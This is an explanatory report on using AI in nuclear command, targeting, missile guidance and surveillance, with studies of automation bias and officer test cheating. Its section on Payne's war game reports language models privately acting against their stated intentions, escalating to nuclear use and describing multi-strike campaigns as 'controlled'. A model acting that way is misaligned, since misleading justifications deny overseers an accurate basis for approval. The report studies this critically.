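The traffic volume and the number of forgeries are invented, because the real figures are secret or unknown. If forgeries were ten times as common, about 20 percent of the alarms in the middle row would be correct. Even at the assumed rate, an alarm in that row raises the chance that a message is forged from about one in 3.7 million to about one in 41. That may justify a telephone call even if it does not justify rejecting the order.

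The detector's average false-alarm rate could also be much lower than its rate for launch orders. Most of the 100 daily messages would be routine reports and tests, and a real launch order would differ from them in content, timing and perhaps route. The detector could average one false alarm in 100,000 messages and still wrongly flag one genuine launch order in ten.

The base rate also works differently when launch orders are considered separately from other messages, because real and forged launch orders are both extremely rare. If a crew received an apparently valid launch order with no sign of a crisis, nobody could calculate from past traffic whether a real order or an error was more likely. The sensible response would be to seek confirmation if time allowed, and a fixed procedure could require that without a detector.

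### Advice and the power to hold a message

A detector that only advises would show a warning while the message continued to the crew. The warning would help only if it was correct and someone acted on it in time. False alarms would take up officers' attention and could make them hesitate. People may also give the warnings too much or too little weight, as discussed in the section on experiments.

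A detector that could hold messages would stop a forgery that the crew missed, but it would also delay every genuine order it wrongly flagged. Suppose wartime conditions caused it to flag 2 percent of genuine launch orders. If the same detector controlled all the links, these delays would be a common-cause failure, and adding links would not reduce the rate.

The value of a hold depends largely on how a forgery might happen. A forger without the key might have one chance in a million of beating a sound code. A detector that caught 90 percent of forgeries would reduce this to one in ten million, a very small gain for a 2 percent risk of delay. A forger with a stolen key would succeed every time without the detector and 10 percent of the time with it. The case for a hold therefore depends on how likely key theft or insider misuse is, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

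People who agree on all these numbers could still disagree about the hold, because the two errors do different kinds of harm. Accepting a forged order could start a nuclear war. Delaying a genuine one could prevent retaliation after a war had begun, and an adversary who expected the delay might be more willing to attack. Someone who considers a wrongful launch much worse would accept more false alarms than someone who thinks deterrence depends on retaliation being certain.

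An enemy could also exploit the hold by adding interference to make a genuine message look suspicious. A time limit would reduce the damage. For example, the detector could alert the command post and release the message after one minute unless an officer cancelled it. But a forged message would also be released after a minute unless someone could investigate it in that time.

A less risky design would leave the decision with people. It would pass the message to the crew at once, and the detector would automatically request a second copy by another route. The crew could compare the two copies if they had time to wait, and would otherwise still have the order and the result of the code check.

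### Certifying software that keeps changing

The Air Force has to certify that equipment and software meet safety, security and reliability standards before using them with nuclear weapons. This process suits a fixed program that changes once in several years better than a machine-learning model, which engineers would have to test again after each retraining.

Direct testing of the detector in the earlier example would be slow. To be 95 percent confident that it raises a false alarm on fewer than one genuine message in 100,000, testers would need to run it on about 300,000 genuine messages without a false alarm. At 100 messages a day, this would take more than eight years. If engineers retrained the detector every month, each version would be replaced long before its test finished.

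Testers can shorten the wait by running a new version on recorded messages, which might take minutes and would show whether retraining had damaged the program's performance on past traffic. But the recordings would contain no nuclear war, no genuine launch order and few serious intrusions. Simulated cases can fill some of these gaps if their writers anticipate the right conditions. Correll wrote that simulated training can't fully capture the "fog, friction, and realism of warfare", and the same limit applies to simulated software tests.

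One remedy is to freeze the program after testing so that it no longer learns in service. Every crew would then use the version that engineers had examined, which suits nuclear planners' preference for predictable software. But jammers and intruders keep changing their methods, so a frozen intrusion detector could become less useful every month. A frozen routing program might last longer if the radios and their surroundings changed slowly.

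Engineers could also put a simple fixed-rule program around the learned one. The outer program might allow only approved links, forbid any change to the message and send the order over every link if the learned program did not respond within a second. Engineers could then concentrate on certifying the outer program, which they can read and test more completely. The outer program would prevent the worst errors they had foreseen, but the learned program could still make a poor choice among the approved options.

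*Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a standard method for assessing AI across NC3 and warhead maintenance. Evaluators would test whether a model invents information, how people use it and how it behaves under attack. The tests would include operators who were tired, distracted or under pressure. The memo also recommends adding the Pentagon's AI office and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds experimental technology, to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates nuclear programmes between the defence and energy departments.

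Testing the operators together with the software is the strongest part of the proposal, because a program that works well alone may still mislead a tired officer. But five organisations would write the framework and two would lead its use, which could make it harder to determine who had approved a program. Hays already finds that too many NC3 responsibilities are divided among different bodies. Mishra said in her interview that the main nuclear powers had not agreed how to test the robustness of algorithms in critical systems. The United States could adopt its own tests without an agreement, but other countries would have little reason to trust the results.

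Rose was more optimistic and thought robust testing, validation and oversight could reduce the risks enough to deliver AI that works as intended. That seems most achievable for software that never handles an order. An intrusion detector that reads copies of network traffic can stay outside the certified equipment, so its operators can update it when attackers change their methods. This may help explain why cybersecurity is the area where Scharre and Depp saw progress.

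## AI in nuclear targeting and missile guidance

Targeting software helps decide where the weapons go, so it has more influence than an intrusion detector, which can protect an order without changing its effect. "Targeting" covers several jobs, and different people are responsible for each.

| Task | Who or what does it | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets and building strike options | STRATCOM and the regional commands, with intelligence agencies | The president and senior officials set the guidance, and only the president can order a strike |
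| Loading target data into a missile | Missile crews and technical staff | Commanders, under procedures that are mostly secret |
| Steering the missile in flight | The missile's guidance system | Nobody after launch, though officials certify the system beforehand |

### How planners build an option

The president sets the aims of nuclear planning, the secretary of defense adds policy detail, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs gives commanders military instructions, according to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*. Civilians have used such guidance for decades to widen a president's choices. The National Security Archive describes a 1974 directive that had commanders prepare attacks ranging from limited to major.

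STRATCOM and the regional commands then nominate and select targets. For each one, engineers build a numerical model of the structure and estimate how it would respond to explosions of different sizes. The Defense Intelligence Agency stores the result as a "vulnerability number" in a national database. In the next step, weaponeering, planners compare the power and accuracy of the available weapons with the target's strength, size and defences, and choose an aim point. Finally, they assign particular missiles and aircraft and work out the timing.

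STRATCOM plans each sortie itself, so the armed services write no supporting plans, according to the US Air Force's *Planning Considerations* (2020). This keeps control in one place, but it also means there is no separate service plan that might expose a mistake in STRATCOM's.

The choice of targets affects how useful AI is to planners. Countervalue targeting aims at the industries, resources and institutions that support an enemy's war effort, while counterforce targeting aims at military forces such as missile silos, bomber bases and command centres. A counterforce plan needs much more searching because some military targets move or are hidden underground, whereas factories stay in place. Schneider (2025) quotes an official description of the 2024 American guidance, which "does not rely on a counter-value or minimum-deterrence approach".

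### Adaptive planning

Planners prepare most options in peacetime. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-72* (2020), the American military's doctrine for nuclear operations, explains that this gives them time to find gaps in intelligence and to estimate wanted and unwanted effects. But some important targets appear only after a conflict has begun, and planners handle these through adaptive planning. They can fit a strike on a new target into an existing plan, modify a plan made for a similar crisis, or write a new one.

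Nuclear war planning and retargeting do not require AI. A Nautilus Institute history (2015) of 1990s planning lists a Strategic War Planning System and a separate retargeting system for submarine missiles. The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy named "adaptive nuclear planning" as one of the five essential functions of NC3, as Hays notes. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, interpret the phrase as a move towards AI tools that continuously generate and re-rank strike options. STRATCOM may be heading in that direction, but the phrase could equally describe a staff using ordinary computers. The three authors acknowledge that they inferred much of their account from open sources.

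In their description, software would merge satellite images, drone surveillance and other intelligence into an up-to-date list of targets. It would rank the targets by threat, importance and position, suggest which weapon to reassign, and perhaps prepare the technical details of a strike. Experienced officers would review the changes and could override them. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to play a larger part in warning and decision support than in adaptive targeting.

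An officer who reviews a ranked list sees what the program put near the top, but has a harder time noticing what it left out or ranked five-hundredth. A useful review therefore needs some access to the underlying intelligence, and that takes time. Producing options faster, as General Cotton wants, would leave less time for this review.

### Searching, matching and checking

Machine learning has the most to offer in the search for targets. A program can compare thousands of satellite images and flag objects that resemble missile launchers far faster than human analysts could. Machine learning might also speed up engineering simulations. A neural network trained on the results of a slow simulation can quickly approximate new results, and engineers can run the full simulation on a sample to measure the error.

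Matching weapons to targets is a more mathematical problem. The US Department of Defense calculates the probability that a weapon arrives by multiplying three others: that the weapon works, that it survives an enemy attack before launch, and that it gets through the defences. Multiplying the result by the probability of sufficient damage gives the "damage expectancy":

damage expectancy = reliability × survival before launch × penetration × probability of damage

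With invented values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9, the damage expectancy is about 69 percent. Planners can assign a second weapon to the same target, which they call layering. If the two weapons succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 91 percent.

Choosing the best weapon for each target in turn can produce a poor plan. Suppose weapon A has a 90 percent chance of destroying a bunker and an 80 percent chance of destroying a radar, while weapon B's chances are 80 and 30 percent. If the bunker is assigned first, it gets A, which leaves B for the radar, and the plan destroys 1.2 targets on average. Sending A to the radar and B to the bunker raises the average to 1.6.

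There are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten weapons to ten targets, one to each. Standard optimisation methods can find the best assignment without trying them all or using machine learning. The problem becomes much harder when planners can send several weapons to one target and must also consider flight times, routes and fallout. AI might then find good plans faster than other methods. An ordinary program could recalculate the damage expectancy of each plan, so nobody would have to trust the AI's own figures.

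Planners must also check for fratricide, in which one nuclear explosion damages or deflects another weapon on its way to a nearby target. A plan with 100 weapons has 4,950 pairs to check. A fixed-rule program can check them quickly, and engineers can test its rules.

Legal review is less suited to software, which can estimate casualties and fallout but can't settle what counts as excessive harm to civilians. Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military objective, and it requires commanders to involve a military lawyer in planning.

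AI would therefore help most with finding targets, where its errors are also hardest to detect. Planners can check a damage estimate by recalculating it from a formula, but they need other evidence to find out whether a blurred shape is a missile launcher.

### A wrong target in an authentic order

The damage formula works only if the target is where the planners think it is. Accuracy enters the calculation through the circular error probable, or CEP, the radius within which half of the weapons should land. If misses follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance of landing within a distance *R* of the aim point is:

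1 − 0.5^((*R*/CEP)²)

Suppose a weapon has a CEP of 100 metres and must land within 200 metres of a buried command post to destroy it. The formula gives about a 94 percent chance of success. If an image-recognition program has confused the command post with a mine entrance five kilometres away, the formula still gives 94 percent, but the real chance is close to zero. Layering doesn't help, because the bad database entry is a common-cause failure that sends every weapon aimed with it to the same wrong place.

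Such an error could pass uncorrected through every stage of the order process. For example, a program might label a line of fuel lorries as mobile missile launchers during a crisis. An analyst accepts the label, and planners add the lorries to a strike option. The president's briefing describes this option as a limited attack on missile launchers, and the president approves the attack. The command post then issues an EAM. According to Saltini and colleagues, pre-programmed systems can compose and authenticate these messages quickly once a person has decided.

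The crew would receive an authentic order, just as people in Hawaii received a false alert sent with valid credentials. The message probably contains only the choice of plan, in which case neither crew member would have evidence about the target and the two-person rule wouldn't help.

Faster data links remove some of the remaining chances to notice a mistake. Saltini and colleagues describe CANES, a shared computer network on American ships and submarines that can pass new targeting data to the right onboard system without anyone transferring it by hand. As with the REACT console, this means one fewer person is in a position to question the data.

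The best time to catch a false target is before the option reaches the president. A second team could examine the site with a different sensor before seeing the program's answer. The briefing could also state which targets people had confirmed and which only software had identified. Both measures take time, so they suit options prepared in advance better than plans that staff write during an attack.

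### Loading and steering a ballistic missile

Loading target data is mostly exact copying, so machine learning is of as little use here as in sending an EAM. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed not to aim their missiles at each other in peacetime, and American ICBMs reportedly hold ocean coordinates by default. A crew with a valid order must therefore select the real target before launch. The software has to retrieve the right data and confirm that it has not changed.

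Once launched, a ballistic missile steers mainly by inertial guidance. Accelerometers measure the acceleration from the rocket's thrust, and gyroscopes track the missile's orientation. The guidance computer adds up the accelerations to find the missile's velocity, and the velocities to find its position. It also accounts for gravity, which accelerometers cannot sense. The thrust ends when the missile reaches the right position and velocity. Small adjustments may follow before the warhead separates and coasts to the target.

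The measurements must be extremely precise. If an accelerometer reads too high by 0.0001 metres per second squared, about one hundred-thousandth of the Earth's gravity, the computed speed is wrong by 1.8 centimetres per second after three minutes of powered flight. Over 1,600 seconds of coasting, that error alone would shift the warhead by about 29 metres. If the error lies along the direction of flight, the Earth's curvature can make the miss several times larger.

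A missile in a silo starts from a carefully surveyed point. A submarine's position and heading are less certain, so the American Trident missile also sights a chosen star after it leaves the thick part of the atmosphere. An optical sensor measures the star's direction, and the computer compares it with the predicted direction. The missile can then use any difference to correct errors in its starting alignment.

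Neither inertial nor stellar guidance needs a radio signal. Jamming satellite navigation or broadcasting false positions doesn't affect an inertial system, and star sightings are hard to fake. Early American Atlas ICBMs did depend on radio guidance from ground stations, which an enemy could have jammed or destroyed. To mislead a modern missile, an attacker would probably have to tamper with its software, sensors or target data before launch. The supply-chain and insider risks described earlier therefore matter more here than spoofing in flight.

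The same independence makes a launched missile impossible to recall. Engineers fit test missiles with a receiver so that safety staff can destroy one that goes off course, but deployed nuclear missiles reportedly have no such receiver. Adding one might let a president destroy missiles launched by mistake, which would serve the "never" half of the always/never requirement. But an enemy who stole the destruct code might disable a whole retaliatory strike. Bombers avoid part of this dilemma because, according to Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine, their crews can turn back.

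AI could add little to the steering of a ballistic missile. Engineers know the equations of motion well, and the flight lasts only about half an hour.

### Cruise missiles and glide vehicles

A cruise missile flies under power, like a small aircraft, and may take hours to reach its target. Errors in its inertial navigation build up over that time. A good aircraft inertial system can drift by a kilometre or more in an hour, so a long-range cruise missile needs some way to correct its position.

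One old navigation method uses a radar altimeter to measure the rise and fall of the terrain below the missile, and a computer to look for the same pattern in a stored map. The American air-launched nuclear cruise missile navigates this way, without machine learning. Satellite navigation is another option, but it relies on an outside signal that an enemy could jam or spoof.

Researchers, mostly working with drones, are studying neural networks that match camera images to stored satellite pictures. Published experiments have shown that this can correct a drone's estimate of its position without satellite navigation signals. It tends to work less well when the ground looks different from the stored picture, for example because of snow, darkness or cloud, and open water has few features to match. In a nuclear war, smoke, fires and craters would cause the same problem on a much larger scale.

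Target recognition is a separate task. Lockheed Martin says its LRASM, an American anti-ship missile with a conventional warhead, can pick out a particular ship within a group. Image classifiers can make strange mistakes when someone tries to deceive them. In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a toy turtle whose surface pattern made a neural network label it a rifle from almost every angle. Their result doesn't show that the same trick would work on a military sensor, which may use radar or infrared as well as a camera.

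Target recognition adds little to a nuclear weapon aimed at a fixed site, since coordinates are enough. It would be more useful against a mobile launcher that might move during the missile's flight. But the software would then choose what to destroy after the president had ordered the strike and the crew had launched the missile. The president would have approved a type of target and a search area rather than a particular vehicle. This would transfer more control to AI than using it to navigate to a place that people have chosen.

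A hypersonic glide vehicle launches on a rocket, then separates and manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere. In much of the published AI work on glide vehicles, a program tries many sequences of turns in simulation and learns which ones reach the target while avoiding forbidden zones or excessive heat. These studies show that the method can work when the real air behaves like the simulated air, but there is little public flight data to check that. Hot, electrically charged gas around the vehicle can interfere with radio signals, which makes the vehicle harder to spoof or correct. Public sources do not establish that any nuclear-armed glide vehicle uses machine learning in flight.

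### Poseidon and Burevestnik

Russia is developing two nuclear-powered weapons that would travel much further on their own. Poseidon is a very large torpedo, often described as an underwater drone, and Burevestnik is a cruise missile. President Putin presented both in March 2018 and claimed that Burevestnik had practically unlimited range.

In October 2025 General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff, reported that a Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. Norway's military intelligence service confirmed a test launch from the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya, but not the distance. A few days later Putin said that a submarine had launched a Poseidon and that its nuclear power unit had then run for a time. He gave no evidence that the Poseidon had travelled an intercontinental distance.

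The earlier record was poor. American officials linked an August 2019 explosion that killed five Russian nuclear specialists to an attempt to recover a Burevestnik from the sea. The public evidence shows that the programme and its tests are real, but not that either weapon works reliably over the distances Russia claims.

Gerasimov's figures imply an average speed of about 930 kilometres per hour, similar to an airliner's. A weapon that takes 15 hours to arrive is a poor choice for killing leaders before they can respond, which supports O'Brien's doubts about that threat. It makes more sense as a retaliatory weapon that might get around missile defences.

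Because the journey is so long, the war could stop before the weapon arrives, which is hardly a concern with an ICBM. At 100 kilometres per hour, a speed chosen only for illustration, a Poseidon would take more than four days to travel 10,000 kilometres. If the two governments agreed to a ceasefire on the first day and nobody could contact the weapon, it might still destroy a port three days later.

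A recall signal would be difficult to deliver to Poseidon or Burevestnik. Very low frequency radio penetrates seawater only to a limited depth, so a Poseidon would have to come near the surface or trail an antenna, and either might help an enemy find it. Burevestnik could receive radio more easily, but flying low would limit its contact with ground stations, and an enemy might jam satellite links. Both weapons would also need a way to reject a forged recall.

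The designers must decide what the weapon should do if it receives no signal. If it carries on, a cancelled attack could go ahead because a radio failed. If it turns back or disables itself, an enemy can defeat it by jamming. Russia has not said publicly which option it chose, or whether it can recall either weapon.

A weapon could travel alone for a long time without AI by following a stored route with inertial guidance, maps and fixed rules for avoiding obstacles. Machine learning might help it recognise the seabed or avoid defences it had not encountered before. Little is known publicly about either weapon's software.

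### Finding launchers before they fire

Tracking an adversary's missiles before launch may have larger effects than any change to American guidance systems. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (June 2026) argues that AI could encourage attacks "left of launch", meaning earlier on a timeline than an enemy missile's takeoff. These may include cyberattacks, sabotage, or air and missile strikes on launchers. The article traces the first public use of the term to a 2014 memo between the heads of the US Army and Navy.

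One argument is that better tracking of an adversary's launchers makes a first strike more tempting. A government that can't find the launchers has little reason to think it could destroy them. If software reports locations for nearly all of them, commanders may press for a strike while the information is current. The New Republic cites American operations in Iran, where it says AI-supported intelligence helped find leaders and military targets, and raises the concern that the same methods will spread to nuclear forces.

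Part of the Iranian example is well founded. Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks for *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that the Pentagon had used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its Iranian operations. The magazine extends this to strikes on a nuclear power's launchers by inference from contracts and officials' statements. One of its examples is Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions. One Rhombus product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate.

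That is a success rate of 78 percent, but it is little evidence of how well the software would warn of a nuclear attack. A program that predicted no nuclear attack every day would have been right every day since August 1945, but it would be useless. Officials would need to know how often the company's software correctly predicted rare and dangerous events, and how often it raised false alarms.

Even excellent tracking might not make a first strike safe for the attacker. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has the same, independent chance of finding and destroying each one.

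| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker who could destroy 95 percent of a country's launchers would almost certainly face retaliation from some of the rest. This gives the attacker a strong reason for caution, but it may not reassure the country's planners, who can't measure the attacker's success rate and may assume the worst. They also have to consider that a single hidden flaw, such as one in their camouflage, could expose every launcher at once.

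Fear of such tracking could therefore be dangerous even if nobody intends to strike. The New Republic quotes retired Lieutenant General John Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, describing continuous AI monitoring of other states' nuclear forces as "especially destabilizing". A country that doubts its missiles would survive an attack might plan to launch them on warning or let more officers order a launch, and either change would make an accidental war more likely. Submarines offer some protection because they are hard to find, although ChinaTalk's discussion also considers whether future AI could make them easy to detect.

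Defenders of these tools reply that better information can prevent mistakes. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that AI could improve how officials process and verify warning information. Rhombus officials said their software had helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that observers could have mistaken for nuclear escalation.

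Rhombus has a stake in that story, and no independent account appears to confirm it. Still, the mechanism is credible, because an analyst who can see that lorries are taking part in a routine exercise has less reason to advise an attack. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, suggests the best case for AI may be reducing risk in peacetime or early in a crisis, before missiles are flying. Officials then have time to check the result and ask the other side about it.

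A surveillance tool that can show that launchers are in their garages can also supply the garages' coordinates. Whether it lowers or raises the risk depends largely on what weapons the country using it has ready and how that country's leaders plan to use them. Pakistan could not have told from the surveillance alone whether the observer wanted to avoid a misunderstanding or prepare a strike.

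## Experiments on people who check a machine

An analyst reviewing a program's list of missile launchers, or an officer comparing a message drafted by software with the president's words, may have only minutes to decide how far to trust the software's output. Keeping a human in the loop makes the order path safer only if that person would notice the machine's mistakes. The largest experiments on this question tested members of the public, not missile crews, so applying their results to crews requires some care.

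### Trusting a machine too much or too little

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines automation bias as relying on a machine's advice more than its reliability justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting the advice in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that the machine deserves trust. Automation bias might lead an officer to pass a false order, which threatens the "never" half of the always/never requirement, while algorithm aversion might lead an officer to delay a genuine one.

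A single decision rarely shows whether someone trusts a program too much or too little. If a program is right 99 times in 100, an officer who always accepts its answer will sometimes be wrong without having trusted it too much. Stanislav Petrov, who rejected the Soviet satellite warning in 1983, was not showing algorithm aversion if he had good reason to doubt the system. Researchers therefore need to observe many decisions for which they know the right answer.

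Habits in a military unit can also produce automation bias. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The systems were supposed to tell friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. Horowitz and Kahn write that the units' established practice favoured the automated settings, so the operators were less of a safeguard than they appeared.

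### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn tested roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They first did five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each one whether they had been right.

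Ten harder rounds followed, in which participants had 10 or 7 seconds and some or all of the aircraft's identifying features were hidden. After answering, most participants received a recommendation from an AI program or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described some advisers as having had "extensive testing and training" and others as still being tested. Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong.

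Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. This figure understates the advice's influence, because participants had no reason to switch when the advice agreed with them. If the advice was right half the time, as the design implies, it contradicted participants in about half the rounds. If they switched only when contradicted, they did so in about 46 percent of those rounds. The advice was no better than chance, but nothing in the descriptions participants received suggested this.

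People with a moderate knowledge of AI were the most likely to defer to its advice. Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. After receiving AI advice, people at the bottom of the index had a 20 percent chance of switching their answer, compared with 25 percent in the middle and 16 percent at the top. They liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

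The low figure for experts is less certain than the rest because few participants were near the top of the index. Only 25 of the 9,016 got full marks on both questions of the AI quiz. Switching less often also does not necessarily mean judging better, but the study has some evidence on judgement. Among people who had done badly in practice, about half of the switches by those with little AI background corrected a mistake, as expected by chance. The share rose to nearly 70 percent among those with the most background.

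Harder rounds raised the rate of switching by about three and a half percentage points. Those rounds gave people both less time and a worse view of the aircraft, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase came from time pressure.

Participants who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right. This is encouraging for trained crews. But the average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5, and someone who can barely do a task has good reason to take advice. The experiment is a better guide to jobs that officers can't do well unaided, such as telling which radio link an enemy has compromised, than to jobs they have practised for years, such as comparing two codes.

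### Removing the person to make a threat believable

A government might also deliberately remove people from the launch decision. The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader who hands the launch decision to software makes a similar threat.

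Lowther and McGiffin wanted automation for responding to a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, asked whether it could also help an aggressor. They surveyed 800 British adults in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024 and 117 members of the UK Parliament in October 2024. All read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030 and President Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

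In the first version of the story, Putin's warning did not mention nuclear weapons. Respondents then read a version in which he promised to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignored him. Some read that the launch decision remained with Putin, while others read that Russian AI would launch automatically when it detected NATO missiles or aircraft, and that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. The members of Parliament (MPs) read both nuclear versions, in random order.

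An explicit nuclear threat frightened people more than a vague one, whether or not it involved AI. In the first survey, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35 to 56 percent, and support for defying Putin fell from 54 to 45 percent. Automating the threat had additional effects.

| Measure | British public, first survey | MPs |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Up 12.3 percentage points | Up 0.6 points, not statistically significant |
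| Estimated chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake | Up 13 points | Up 1.6 points, not statistically significant |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Strong opposition to defying it was 20 percent, against 10.9 percent without automation | Support for defying it down about 9 points |

The second public survey dropped the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible, but its effect on their willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that part of the original effect came from the stark wording.

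The MPs' answers are harder to explain. They did not think an automated threat was more likely to lead to nuclear use, yet they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their own estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The study tested neither explanation.

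A survey also leaves out much of what a leader would face. The respondents knew that the system was on, whereas a real government would have to judge whether Putin was bluffing. They answered alone, without advisers, allies or new intelligence, and their answers had no consequences. Most MPs would also have no direct part in such a decision. The study is better evidence that leaders could be tempted to automate than that automation would make an opponent back down. A leader who believes that automation frightens an opponent has a reason to remove the human check, even if that belief is wrong.

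The surveys measured only whether people expected accidents, so they can't show whether an automated system would cause more accidents. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have assumed a government would test such a system thoroughly before using it. The testing problems described earlier give little support for that assumption.

### Language models as national leaders

In the Estonian scenario, software would apply a rule that a leader had chosen. A language model could instead decide when to escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete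 surrender to all-out nuclear war.

In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges or smaller yields and are meant for the battlefield. In 76 percent, a player at least threatened a strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice after choosing a less extreme step, because the game sometimes replaced a player's move with a more violent one to simulate accidents. Some of the paper's footnotes still list these two cases as GPT-5.2's choices. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

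In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 percent.

There are good reasons not to read these figures as a forecast. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The instructions also encouraged boldness. One scenario included the warning that a player's opportunity "may not come again", and the game gave some leaders risk-tolerant personalities. Every game had to end with a winner, so a lasting compromise did not count as success. Only some scenarios had deadlines, and Payne concedes that he can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. The sample is also small, since the 17 percent appears to represent one case in six.

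People did not play the same game as the models, so it is unclear how much more aggressive the models were than people. Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. But people also use nuclear weapons in war games. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games with military officers, officials and academics, some of whom had a way to hack the opponent's nuclear command system. In one scenario, 11 to 21 percent of the groups with that advantage launched a nuclear attack.

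The objections weaken the 95 percent figure more than the finding about GPT-5.2. A government that had tested this model only in open-ended games might have judged it cautious, perhaps too cautious. Any decision to launch before incoming warheads land has a deadline, so tests without one would miss the conditions that matter. One game can't show how general the problem is. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers a wider range of situations, including arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

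Requiring a person to approve the model's decision would not remove the danger. The models' explanations for roughly 650 moves ran to about 780,000 words, or about 1,200 words per move. An ordinary reader would need around five minutes to read each one, which is half or more of the time a president might have to decide. The explanations could also mislead. When GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes, its explanation described the move as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". A hurried official who read only those phrases might approve something far more dangerous than they suggest.

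### How missile officers cheated on their tests

The people who check the machine also have weaknesses, so a fair comparison has to use real crews. *34 ICBM launch officers implicated in cheating probe* (Garamone, January 2014) reported that investigators looking into illegal drugs had found evidence of cheating at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. The base had roughly 190 missile launch officers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014).

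By late March the inquiry had grown to 100 officers, and investigators had confirmed the allegations against 79, some of whom had known about the cheating without taking part. According to the transcript of the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), four junior officers were at the centre of the cheating and texted answers to others. The evidence went back to November 2011, so the cheating may have lasted two years.

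Each crew member took three tests a month, each with about 30 questions and a pass mark of 90 percent. Officials called them proficiency tests and did not list the subjects at the briefing, but one officer had sent a photograph of a classified answer. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded Air Force Global Strike Command, said that none of the officers had needed the answers to pass. They cheated to get perfect scores, which commanders sometimes used as the only basis for promotion.

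The investigators put much of the blame on commanders. They found that leaders had tried to eliminate every human error through constant testing and inspection, which made officers afraid to reveal what they did not know. The Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership* quotes the finding that leaders had sent "conflicting messages" about integrity and test results. No commander had taken part in the cheating or known of its specific forms, but the Air Force removed nine of them for poor oversight, and the head of the missile wing resigned. Chuck Hagel, then secretary of defense, ordered wider internal and external reviews of the nuclear forces (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2015).

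Wilson said the inquiry found no cheating at the other missile bases. Reporters at the briefing doubted this, with some reason. Investigators had examined mobile phones at Malmstrom, but elsewhere they relied mainly on asking people, who had a motive to say nothing.

There is no evidence that the cheating affected the handling of a real message, and Wilson said it never put the safety or security of the nuclear force at risk. But it matters for the two-person rule, which depends on each officer's willingness to object when a colleague does something wrong. Deborah Lee James, then secretary of the Air Force, said that events could have been "very different" if one person had spoken up. Commanders could also no longer tell from the tests who needed more training. AI could create a similar problem if commanders judged officers by how often they agreed with the software, because officers would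 learn to agree with it.

The Air Force responded by making the monthly tests pass-fail. It also planned to evaluate crews over a 17-month cycle, using simulators and on-the-job observation. A simulator exercise can include a machine that gives wrong advice, so evaluators can see whether the crew notices.

### Making the second opinion independent

One remedy for automation bias is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer, so that they can compare it with their own. The participants in the aircraft experiment did this, but they could change their answers afterward, and many switched to the adviser's. A stricter procedure would keep the first answer and refer any disagreement to another person or source.

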